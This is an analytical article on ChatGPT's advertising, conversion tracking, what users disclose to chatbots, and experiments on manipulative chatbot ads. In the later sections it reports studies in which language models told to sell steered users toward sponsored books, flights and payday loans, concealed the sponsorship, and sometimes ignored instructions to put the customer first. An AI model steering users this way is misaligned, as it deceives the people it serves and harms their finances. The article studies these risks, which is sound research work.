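The calculation does not depend on why a click becomes more likely. If the estimate had risen because the woman once wrote that she shops when she is lonely, the table would be the same. Only a rule outside the auction could exclude that information. OpenAI's published rule on sensitive topics governs where an ad appears. The help page describes what is used from past chats only as "select signals" and does not list what is excluded, so a user cannot tell from it whether a confession in March could affect an ad beside a harmless question in June.

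### What advertisers receive

OpenAI gives advertisers aggregate figures on views, clicks, click rates, spending, average prices and conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that follow an ad. The company says it withholds users' chats, names, email addresses, precise locations and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. AI Beat's summary supports this by reporting that the pictures in the ads came from OpenAI's servers instead of the merchants'. If a browser fetched them from a merchant's server, the merchant could record the IP address of everyone who saw its ad, including people who never clicked.

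The shoemaker learns more if the woman clicks the ad. Its website then receives her IP address and whatever other information websites ordinarily receive. OpenAI also lets advertisers add fixed labels to the link, so the shoemaker knows which campaign brought her. If it created one campaign with hints about packing for wet cities and another with hints about walking to work, it could make a fair guess from the label about what she had been discussing, but it couldn't be sure, because hints don't guarantee placement. When the test began, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting, which would limit how specific such guesses could become.

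She could also choose to reveal more. Some ads open a Sponsored Agent, a chatbot sponsored by a business, which OpenAI began testing in September (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). If she messages an advertiser through an ad, it sees only the messages she sends it, but someone who has just been talking openly to ChatGPT may be just as open with the advertiser.

### How conversion tracking works

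The shoemaker wants to know whether the ad sold any shoes. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes two tools for finding out. One is a pixel, a piece of OpenAI's code that the shop puts on its web pages. The other is the Conversions API, a connection through which the shop's own computers send the information to OpenAI. Together with the April research on ChatGPT's traffic, this gives a fairly complete picture of what happens after a click:

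1. The ad arrives with encrypted tokens, which are codes that identify it. The researcher found four per ad in traffic from phones whose owners had consented to the study, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*. Only someone with the key can read them.
2. When the woman clicks, her browser stores the link to the ad in a cookie, a small file that websites use to recognise a returning visitor.
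3. OpenAI's code on the shop's pages reports the products she views. If she buys a pair, the shop can report the purchase through the pixel or the API.
4. OpenAI connects the purchase to the click and adds one conversion to the shoemaker's total.

She can break the trail by deleting the two cookies that hold it, which i-SCOOP identifies as __oppref and __oaiq_domain_probe. Deleting them is less certain to work once a shop sends its own records. OpenAI has added connections to Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, whose software makes it easier for advertisers to pass on sales data they already hold.

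OpenAI's privacy promise concerns information that might flow from ChatGPT to advertisers. Conversion tracking sends information from advertisers to OpenAI, which can then learn what its users look at and buy elsewhere. The help page describes ads as drawing on information that "stays within ChatGPT", and its list of signals includes no purchases on other sites. Yet OpenAI told advertisers in May that better measurement would help it show more relevant ads and improve matching. Both statements can be true if OpenAI uses conversions only to learn general patterns, such as that people asking about wet cities often buy shoes, and keeps the woman's own purchase out of her ad profile. OpenAI does not explain this distinction on either page, although it matters to her.

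A recorded conversion doesn't prove that the ad caused the sale, either. The woman was already comparing waterproof shoes and might have bought the same pair without seeing the ad. Advertisers can test this by running ads in some regions but not others and comparing sales, and OpenAI is exploring such experiments with three measurement firms. Its October announcement, as republished by Newsroom America, included early results from partners. The measurement firm DV Rockerbox found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than for each paid-search customer, but the attributed customers include people who would have signed up anyway. Another firm, WorkMagic, reported a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose, which is closer to evidence that the ads caused sales. OpenAI sells the ads and chose both examples, so they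 are weak evidence of how a typical campaign performs.

Conversion data also lets advertisers run conversion-optimised campaigns, in which OpenAI's system looks for people likely to complete a purchase, although the shoemaker can still pay by the click. The current chat may be enough to predict that someone will click on a picture of shoes, but predicting whether she will buy them depends more on her budget, her habits and how urgently she needs them. She may have told ChatGPT all of that in earlier conversations.

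## What do people tell ChatGPT, and what does it reveal about them?

Hitzig worked on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that self-expression was a relatively small share of what people did with the product. This doesn't necessarily contradict her warning five months later about an archive of candor, though a sceptic could cite it against her. The study sorted messages by topic, and people can disclose a great deal while asking for practical help.

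### What the usage study counted

The researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The messages came from adults on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and none of the researchers read them. The economist David Deming, a co-author, explained the procedure in a newsletter post, *ChatGPT really does offer mundane …*. The language model GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. To check the labels, the team tried the same instructions on WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and compared the results with human judgments.

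Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Multiplying that total by the shares Deming reports gives only a rough idea of the corresponding message volumes, because the shares cover a longer period than the total.

| Topic | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 5.1 billion |
| Tutoring and teaching (part of practical guidance) | 10.2% | 1.8 billion |
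| Writing | 28.1% | 5.1 billion |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 3.8 billion |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 760 million |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 340 million |

Deming used the 1.9 per cent figure to rebut a Harvard Business Review claim that therapy and companionship were the main uses of generative AI. He was right about the share, but 1.9 per cent of this traffic is still almost 50 million messages a day. That averages about one message per user every two weeks, though some people probably send dozens and many send none.

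The 1.9 per cent also leaves out many messages a reader would call intimate. Each message gets only one topic, so if a man asks ChatGPT to soften a letter telling his wife he wants a divorce, the classifier may well label it as writing. Health questions come under practical guidance, in a subcategory that also covers fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about a frightening lump is counted with questions about shampoo. Excluding tutoring, practical guidance makes up 18.1 per cent of messages, or about 3.3 billion a week, but that figure also includes how-to advice and creative ideas.

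Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, examined the conversations within such categories. They collected complete chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of them read 400 conversations that a classifier had labelled as expressive. Conversations that contained only emotion were rare. Nearly all included a request, and the personal details made a specific answer possible. One person in India, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap would be acceptable there. No second reader checked this interpretation, but it identifies a real weakness in counting topics, because people often disclose something personal and ask a practical question in the same message.

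### More personal use over time

Personal use has been growing. Deming reports that messages unrelated to work reached 73 per cent of the total, with more than two-thirds of their growth coming from existing groups of users rather than new sign-ups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar pattern in 202,590 conversations running to February 2026. Expressive conversations rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth in all four countries. Between each person's first three active months and their last three, the expressive share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

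The participants do paid online piecework and agreed to sell their chat histories, so they may be less private than most people. The increase is still hard to dismiss, because the same people changed over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparable shift between two generations of OpenAI's models, in which the share of health topics rose by 33 per cent and the share of programming fell by 52 per cent. It interprets the move to sensitive subjects as a possible sign of growing trust.

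Sehgal, Folk and colleagues analysed the donated histories of 766 people in three richer countries, the United States, Britain and Canada, in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026). Their software labelled 16,618 conversations as about health and 6,639 as about mental health, together about one conversation in eight. That share is not directly comparable with the 1.9 per cent, because a conversation can contain many messages and the categories differ.

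Counting people instead of messages or conversations gives even higher numbers. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47.0 per cent of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3 per cent for personal finances and 26.7 per cent for mental health support. Someone who asks a thousand questions about spreadsheets and one about panic attacks barely affects the share of messages about mental health, but the question about panic attacks is still in the archive.

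### People in acute distress

OpenAI has published its own estimates for the most serious cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose chats show each of three kinds of sign:

- possible psychosis or mania: 0.07 per cent
- explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent: 0.15 per cent
- potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15 per cent

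The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at about 560,000 people and the second at about 1.2 million, based on 800 million weekly users. The estimate for emotional attachment is also 1.2 million. OpenAI notes that some people fall into more than one group, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million a week.

The "million people a week" in SiliconANGLE's account of Hitzig's essay probably comes from the suicide estimate. If so, "mental distress" is too broad a term for what that figure measures. The number of people who tell ChatGPT about ordinary anxiety or grief must be much larger.

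To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often real conversations matched them. The signs are so rare that small error rates can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800,000 of the 800 million users are in danger. Software that recognises 90 per cent of them finds 720,000. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds about 799,000 false alarms, so more than half of the people it counts are not in danger.

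OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may "change materially". It did not publish its detection error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the figures. The figures could also be too low, since the suicide estimate for users counts only explicit indicators and many people only hint at suicidal thoughts. The filters that keep ads out of vulnerable conversations presumably face the same trade-off between false positives and missed cases, and when they miss a case, an ad can appear in that conversation.

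### What a model can infer

People also reveal things they never state. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for low-potassium recipes, then asks how much fluid is in a bowl of soup, and a week later wants help asking his manager for three mornings off every week. He hasn't mentioned his kidneys, but a language model can infer that he is probably on dialysis, because it has learned from text that dialysis patients often limit potassium and fluid and typically have three sessions a week. Deleting ChatGPT's stored memories doesn't necessarily remove these clues.

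In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much personal information one conversation reveals. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about mental health, with instructions to keep personal information private by default. A second model played the chatbot without seeing the profile. A model then tried to infer 21 attributes from the transcript, such as age, occupation, marital status and history of counselling.

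The model found enough evidence to guess roughly nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses 94.3 per cent of the time. On average, it recovered 33 per cent of the profile counting only first guesses, and 41 per cent counting the top three.

These results probably overstate what a real chat reveals about mental health. The simulated patients gave evidence of how depressed they were in 86 per cent of conversations, compared with 27 per cent in a collection of real counselling transcripts. They were more guarded than real people about age, sex and education, so the results probably understate what a real chat reveals about those. The top-three score also overstates the model's performance, because one attribute has only three possible values. The researchers counted an attribute as recovered whether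 the model deduced it or the simulated patient stated it, so the test measures how much a chat exposes in general more than how well the model deduces.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories instead. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions that software had drawn from their own past chats, and judged 77.2 per cent of them accurate. Most participants were more curious than upset, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. When one woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." The sample is tiny, and people can be too quick to accept descriptions of themselves as accurate, so the similarity to Wang's 76.5 per cent is probably a coincidence.

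Other attempts have been much less successful. Sehgal and colleagues asked participants to complete a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms, then tried to predict from language alone who had scored above the threshold for moderate symptoms. Given one person above the threshold and one below it, their best model would correctly identify the person above it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the people it flagged, 34 per cent were above the threshold, compared with 25 per cent of all participants. The researchers concluded that this was far too weak for screening.

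These results differ because the best model in Sehgal's study used the frequency of certain kinds of words, while Wang's used whole conversations, including what people said about their lives. Wang's simulated patients had also been told to act out the profile that the model was meant to infer. So a chatbot company can learn a lot from someone who describes her circumstances, but it can't reliably infer her psychology from her choice of pronouns.

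*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared ChatGPT's estimates of people's traits with their own answers to a personality test. After naturalistic conversation, the two correlated only weakly, at 0.126 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimates therefore accounted for under 2 per cent of the differences between people (the square of the correlation). When the researchers instructed the chatbot to draw out information about personality, the average correlation rose to 0.438, and the share accounted for rose to about 19 per cent.

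That difference matters more to Hitzig's argument than either number. A chatbot can ask people questions, whereas a search engine has only what they type. There is no evidence that OpenAI has ChatGPT question people for advertisers' benefit, and its separation of ads from answers is meant to prevent that. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) gathered 62,090 real chats from 668 people. They warn that knowing someone's personality can help others influence them. Whether that knowledge makes an ad more persuasive is a separate empirical question.

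### Is the archive unprecedented?

Part of the archive has a precedent in Google's search records. About a fifth of all messages are requests for information, a category Deming calls the closest substitute for web search.

Practical guidance supports Hitzig's argument better. As Deming points out, ChatGPT can tailor a plan to someone's needs and change it as they respond, while web search is static. To get that plan, people have to describe their situation. A search history might show that a woman looked up divorce lawyers, while a chat might also include what her husband said, why she stayed last time and how much money she has. An analyst could guess some of this from enough searches, but in the chat she has written it down herself.

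Private messages are harder to distinguish from ChatGPT conversations. Emails and texts to friends contain confessions, reasons and arguments, often over many years, and may be more candid than anything in ChatGPT. However, several large messaging services encrypt messages so that the company can't read them, and the recipient knows the writer and may judge them. Social media posts are less similar because people write them for an audience. A therapist's notes may be the closest in content, but thousands of separate practices hold them under professional duties of confidentiality. Wang and colleagues note that users sometimes wrongly assume chatbots offer similar protection.

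Language models have also made the older archives more revealing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that could identify pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision, using what they had written rather than chatbot conversations. Any company with a large store of old emails or searches could now use a model to read it, so the ability to draw inferences does not set OpenAI apart.

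Hitzig's "no precedent" is therefore too strong if it means that no company ever held information this sensitive. It is easier to defend if it means that no single company could previously read hundreds of millions of people's explanations of their problems, given in their own words to a system that asks follow-up questions.

### Would people say less if they saw ads?

Hitzig partly attributes this candor to people's belief that ChatGPT had no ulterior agenda. Research on disclosure suggests other causes that have little to do with business models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues, which found that people in some settings disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person, and a 2018 study by Ho, Hancock and Miner, which found that confiding in a chatbot had similar emotional effects to confiding in a human. Wang and colleagues' review of later work reports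 that human-like cues and empathetic replies can increase disclosure even among people who otherwise guard their privacy.

People also keep sharing personal information when they have reason to be careful. The survey respondents who asked ChatGPT about health and money had clear reservations about chatbot privacy. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documents identifiable details about users and other people in WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share with researchers. If a consent form didn't stop them, a small ad label under an answer might not either. But people see a consent form once, while ads would regularly remind them that the conversation has commercial value.

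People do care who benefits. Monteiro's participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 if ChatGPT's maker used the inferences to improve conversations, but only 2.58 if advertisers used them to target ads. OpenAI's arrangement falls between the two, because OpenAI does the targeting itself. Whether people accept it may depend on whether they see it as the platform using their information or as advertising.

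People can feel uncomfortable about ads and still tell ChatGPT as much as before, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether ads make people hold back. Researchers could run one with donated chat histories, without OpenAI's help. Sehgal and colleagues recruited their participants in the spring of 2026, after the American ad test had begun, so histories like theirs can cover the same person before and after the first ads. Researchers would need to know which plan each person was on. They would also need to account for people who left ChatGPT because of the ads, since their leaving would not show up as shorter or more guarded chats.

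## Can a chatbot's advertising manipulate its users?

A company can know a lot about someone without using that knowledge to manipulate them. Whether ChatGPT's ads could manipulate people depends on how the ads use what the company knows and how strongly people respond. Researchers have begun to test both, but mostly with ads that look quite different from the ones OpenAI launched.

### Where persuasion ends

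Suppose a coach sells a $300 package of interview practice, and a woman on the Free plan asks ChatGPT to help her prepare for a job interview. In earlier chats she said that she lost her last job, feels like a fraud and spends money when she panics.

The ad is persuasion if ChatGPT answers her question fully and a labelled box below the answer gives the price and contents of the package, because she knows that someone paid for the ad and can weigh the offer. It becomes manipulation if ChatGPT instead tells her in its answer that people with her history rarely succeed without coaching, and recommends this coach without mentioning the payment or the free practice sessions at her local library. The package and the price are the same, but she now decides based on a false impression.

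*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation: be truthful, give as much information as the other person needs, be relevant, and be clear. The second version of the ad breaks at least the first two.

An ad can manipulate someone without violating Grice's maxims. A truthful box could still exploit her if the system showed it at midnight before the interview because she buys when she panics, just as the late-night loan ad would exploit the man worried about his rent. She would know from the label that someone had paid for the ad, but not why she was seeing it at that moment. An ad can therefore manipulate her either by misleading her about something that would change her decision or by exploiting a moment when her judgment is weak.

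Influence is easier to measure than manipulation. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define it as the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen with the commercial intervention) − P(product chosen without it)

If 30 in 100 people buy the coaching with the ad and 20 in 100 similar people buy it without, the influence is 10 percentage points. An honest, useful ad can score highly on this measure and a manipulative one can fail, so an experiment also has to show how the ad worked. That depends partly on the kind of ad:

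| Kind of ad | What the user sees | In ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled box | An ad below a finished answer | Since February 2026 |
| Sponsored passage | A paid recommendation inside the answer | No |
| Model told to sell | A chatbot that promotes sponsored products as it advises | No |
| Sponsored Agent | A separate, labelled chat with a business's chatbot | In testing since September 2026 |

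### A model told to sell

The largest of these experiments tested a chatbot instructed to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

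| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points. The results did not differ significantly among the five models.

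The detection score starts with the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, then averages it across people. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22.3 per cent of people noticed any bias. They usually named the right books, so the low scores come mainly from people who noticed nothing.

The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but they did this so often that it could not explain why only some users chose those books. Warnings about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them best predicted that a user would choose a sponsored one. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal. Still, the pattern fits the first kind of manipulation, because a user can discount lavish praise more easily than she can notice what the chatbot left out about another book.

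The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower in the group that saw the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranged from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so labels could still have a useful effect. The two groups also took part at different times. The labelled group's sessions ran from 9 to 11 February, when OpenAI launched its ads and Hitzig published her essay, so the news may have made some of those participants warier.

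It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. In the chats, the software picked each sponsored book at random from the five closest matches to a request, so on average the sponsored book suited the reader as well as the other four did. Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the models had created genuine conviction. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) interprets this more cautiously, as no significant decline in one measured outcome. The cautious reading seems better, because a choice between a book and a dollar is weak evidence of whether someone would regret an expensive purchase.

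The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It also fell by 3.2 points among people who had used the neutral chatbot, so people may have been reacting largely to learning about the hidden sponsorship, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

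An earlier experiment with a simpler choice supports the same conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant running on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences while subtly steering them towards one product. Participants rated that product 19 per cent more attractive.

### When the sponsored product is worse

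The sponsored books were as good as the others, so the book experiment could not show what a model does when the sponsor's product is bad for the user. Wu and colleagues tested this without human participants. They gave 23 models the role of booking assistant and a prompt that suggested, but didn't require, favouring certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one.

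Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. When a customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88 per cent of trials.

The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, yet it hid the sponsorship in 98 per cent of cases.

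In one test, a customer with serious money problems asked for advice, and the prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans, but every other model in the test did so at least 60 per cent of the time.

The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well-off (64.1 per cent of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6 per cent). A charitable explanation is that a high fare is less of a burden to richer travellers. But the customers never asked the models to estimate what they could afford, and a chatbot with years of a user's chats could estimate this much more precisely.

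Telling a model to put the customer first did not reliably fix the problem. Many models improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when instructed to consider only the customer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models, ten of them open-source, and found nearly the same baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, 0.81 compared with 0.86 in the original. A short request from the user sharply reduced sponsored recommendations, as the title suggests. This defence is easy to use, but someone who doesn't suspect the chatbot has little reason to try it.

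Both the book and flight results depend on giving the advising model a reason to sell. OpenAI says it keeps ads and bids away from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, so the results show what could happen if OpenAI changed that design and are a good argument for keeping it.

### A sponsored passage inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, tested ads that a chatbot wove into its answers. They recruited 179 Americans and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. About a third saw no ads, a third saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response. Each person spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

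In the background, software sorted each request into one of 576 topics, inferred the user's interests and personality, and picked a product at random from ten that fitted the topic. The chatbot then worked the product into its reply. It did this almost eight times per conversation on average, probably more often than a company would risk.

Even so, about half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled ads than when they had none, perhaps because a named product makes advice look more specific. When the researchers asked about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

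These results show that people can miss ads inside answers, but not that the ads changed what anyone bought. With about 60 people in each main group, the study could detect only fairly large differences. No group saw ads unrelated to their profiles, so the study cannot show whether the personal information made any difference.

ChatGPT's format avoids the main problem in this study because it labels a separate ad box rather than a whole response that contains an ad somewhere. But participants who wanted fewer ads tended to ask the chatbot to stop showing them instead of using the link, and ChatGPT's users may likewise ask in the chat before they look for the settings.

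### A labelled box below the answer

Researchers have the least direct evidence about the kind of ad that ChatGPT launched with. The closest match in the book experiment was the neutral chatbot, which put sponsored books first but didn't argue for them, and its effect was small. However, those books had no labels and appeared among the chatbot's own suggestions, whereas an ad in ChatGPT is separate from the answer and includes text written to sell.

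In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the position and labelling of ads separately. They matched an ad to each of 258 conversations and made versions with the ad before, early in, late in or after the answer. People then compared the versions in pairs, once with the ads labelled and once without, and answered six questions about each pair, such as which read more smoothly and which felt less manipulative, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

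People generally preferred the positions where the ad was harder to notice. Labelling the ad shifted their preference towards the end of the response, which supports OpenAI's decision to put labelled ads below the answer. There is also a commercial temptation to go against users' apparent preference, because advertisers want people to notice their ads.

The comparison is still imperfect. The ad after the answer was a short passage joined to the text rather than a separate box. The judges were also reading other people's conversations, and they said which ad they would click if they had to. They could judge whether an ad interrupted a conversation, but they had no way to tell whether it would exploit a fear the user might have confessed months earlier.

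The evidence so far gives little reason to think that an ordinary contextual ad in a labelled box manipulates people. But none of these experiments tested a fair-looking ad that a system had chosen using years of private chats, which is closer to what Hitzig feared.

### Sponsored Agents

The book experiment is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing seven months after the launch. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, published on the Korean news site iNews24, that OpenAI clearly labels chats with these agents as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations.

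That resembles the group for which Salvi and colleagues combined persuasion with a warning and labels, where 55.5 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book. The figure does not apply directly to Sponsored Agents, because those participants had asked for general advice, while someone who opens a Sponsored Agent has already chosen to talk to a seller and probably expects it to favour its own products. The agent may also have fewer chances to play down rivals' products if it mostly discusses one company's range.

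It could still mislead people who ask for a comparison. Suppose the woman preparing for her interview asks the coach's agent whether the library's free sessions would be enough. The agent could truthfully say that they are shorter but leave out that the same coach runs them. She would know from a label on the chat that the agent has an interest in the answer, but not which fact it left out.

An agent can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. If the coach's main advantage is evening appointments, the agent might ask whether evenings suit her and never ask about her budget. Her answers would be her own, but she would be thinking about the purchase in terms that favour the coach.

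If the agent can't see her earlier chats, it can't use them for the second kind of manipulation. But she could still give it the same information herself, especially if she had just been talking openly to ChatGPT. None of these experiments tested whether people notice that they are now talking to the agent instead of ChatGPT, or whether they become more guarded when they do.

### Does personal information make an ad more persuasive?

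The force of Hitzig's warning depends partly on whether knowing more about a person makes an ad more persuasive, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) summarises research by Matz and colleagues in which messages that GPT-3 tailored to people's personality traits persuaded them more than generic messages did. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reviews another experiment, in which GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponents and was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials. This doesn't show that the information helped, though, because GPT-4 might have won without it.

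Personalised messages have been less impressive when compared with a good generic message. According to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), other large studies found that tailoring messages to the individual added little. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a company that misreads its users could get worse results by personalising.

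There is also little research on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested it. In the book experiment, conversations in which the model tailored its pitch more heavily to the reader were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. This suggests that tailoring may help persuade readers, but some may have given the model more information to use because they were already interested.

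Two things limit how far these findings apply to ChatGPT. Most of the studies used thin profiles, such as age, politics or a personality score, whereas the archive can contain a person's own account of her fears. They also changed the wording of a message, while ChatGPT's system uses past chats mainly to choose which ad to show, which can help an advertiser even with the same wording. According to 최, OpenAI is introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's text to the conversation, which may narrow this second difference.

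A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of people buy a product after seeing a generic ad. Personalising the ad makes the most vulnerable 2 per cent of people 30 points more likely to buy, and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.6 points, and researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. The studies that found little effect are therefore evidence that personalised ads can't control people in general, but very weak evidence that they can't exploit someone in trouble.

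### Do the tools to understand it exist?

Hitzig's claim that nobody has the tools to understand this kind of manipulation is too broad. Salvi and colleagues finished their first study on 26 January, two weeks before her essay appeared. In a randomised experiment, they measured how much a chatbot changed people's choices, how many noticed and how some reacted when they learned the truth. Researchers could adapt the method to other products and kinds of ads.

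Her claim is stronger for influence that is harder to observe. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence: mentioning a product, framing the information around it, redirecting what a user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over a long period. They conclude that existing work concentrates on product mentions, which are the easiest to observe, and that there are no established methods for detecting, measuring or disclosing the deeper levels.

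Even product mentions can be hard to detect. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise ads in chatbot answers. It was about 98 per cent accurate on crudely inserted ads, but missed more natural or implicit ones until the team added harder examples to its training. Framing effects are harder still to detect, because showing that a chatbot undersold the library's free sessions requires knowing what it would have written without a sponsor.

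Language models can't yet replace the people in such research. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons as their human judges. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

Hitzig also doubted that anyone could prevent the manipulation. Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot had no instruction to sell, and the models behind it described sponsored and other books in almost indistinguishable language. Keeping commercial goals away from the advising model therefore appears to guard against slanted advice, but it doesn't protect users from an ad system that picks the right moment to show a fair-looking ad.

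Labels are a weaker protection. The evidence from the book experiment is inconclusive, but a study of flattery also raises doubts about whether labels work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered their trust, by 0.18 standard deviations on one measure, but had little effect on how far they followed the chatbot's advice. Advice about a quarrel differs from an ad, but in both cases people can know that a source is biased without working out how to correct for it.

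### What outsiders can measure and what only OpenAI can see

Outside researchers can check where ads appear by collecting many pages automatically. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 search pages with AI-written summaries over 40 days and found ads on 164 of them, but none inside a summary. A similar audit of ChatGPT could check how ads are labeled and whether they appear in sensitive conversations. But test accounts lack a real user's history, so they reveal little about how the system uses it.

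To study whether ads manipulate users, researchers need volunteers to donate their chats, their ad history, which lists brand names and times, and OpenAI's explanations of why they saw particular ads. A researcher could then look for patterns, such as more ads for loans or diets after someone has had a bad week. The explanations would help only if they listed the signals that actually determined which ads people saw.

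In a stronger test, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of their volunteers to turn off ad personalisation, then compare the ads each group saw and clicked. To distinguish a click rate of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent, they would need about 5,300 ad views in each group. If each volunteer saw 20 ads a month, a one-month study would need about 265 people per group, and somewhat more because the same person tends to respond to different ads in similar ways.

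Clicks alone would not show manipulation, so researchers could reuse the debriefing from the book experiment, telling people why the system had chosen an ad and asking whether they still wanted the product. If people regretted purchases from personalised ads but not those from contextual ads, Hitzig's concern would look much more serious. However, volunteers would know which setting they had, and people who agree to share their chats may be unusually unconcerned about privacy.

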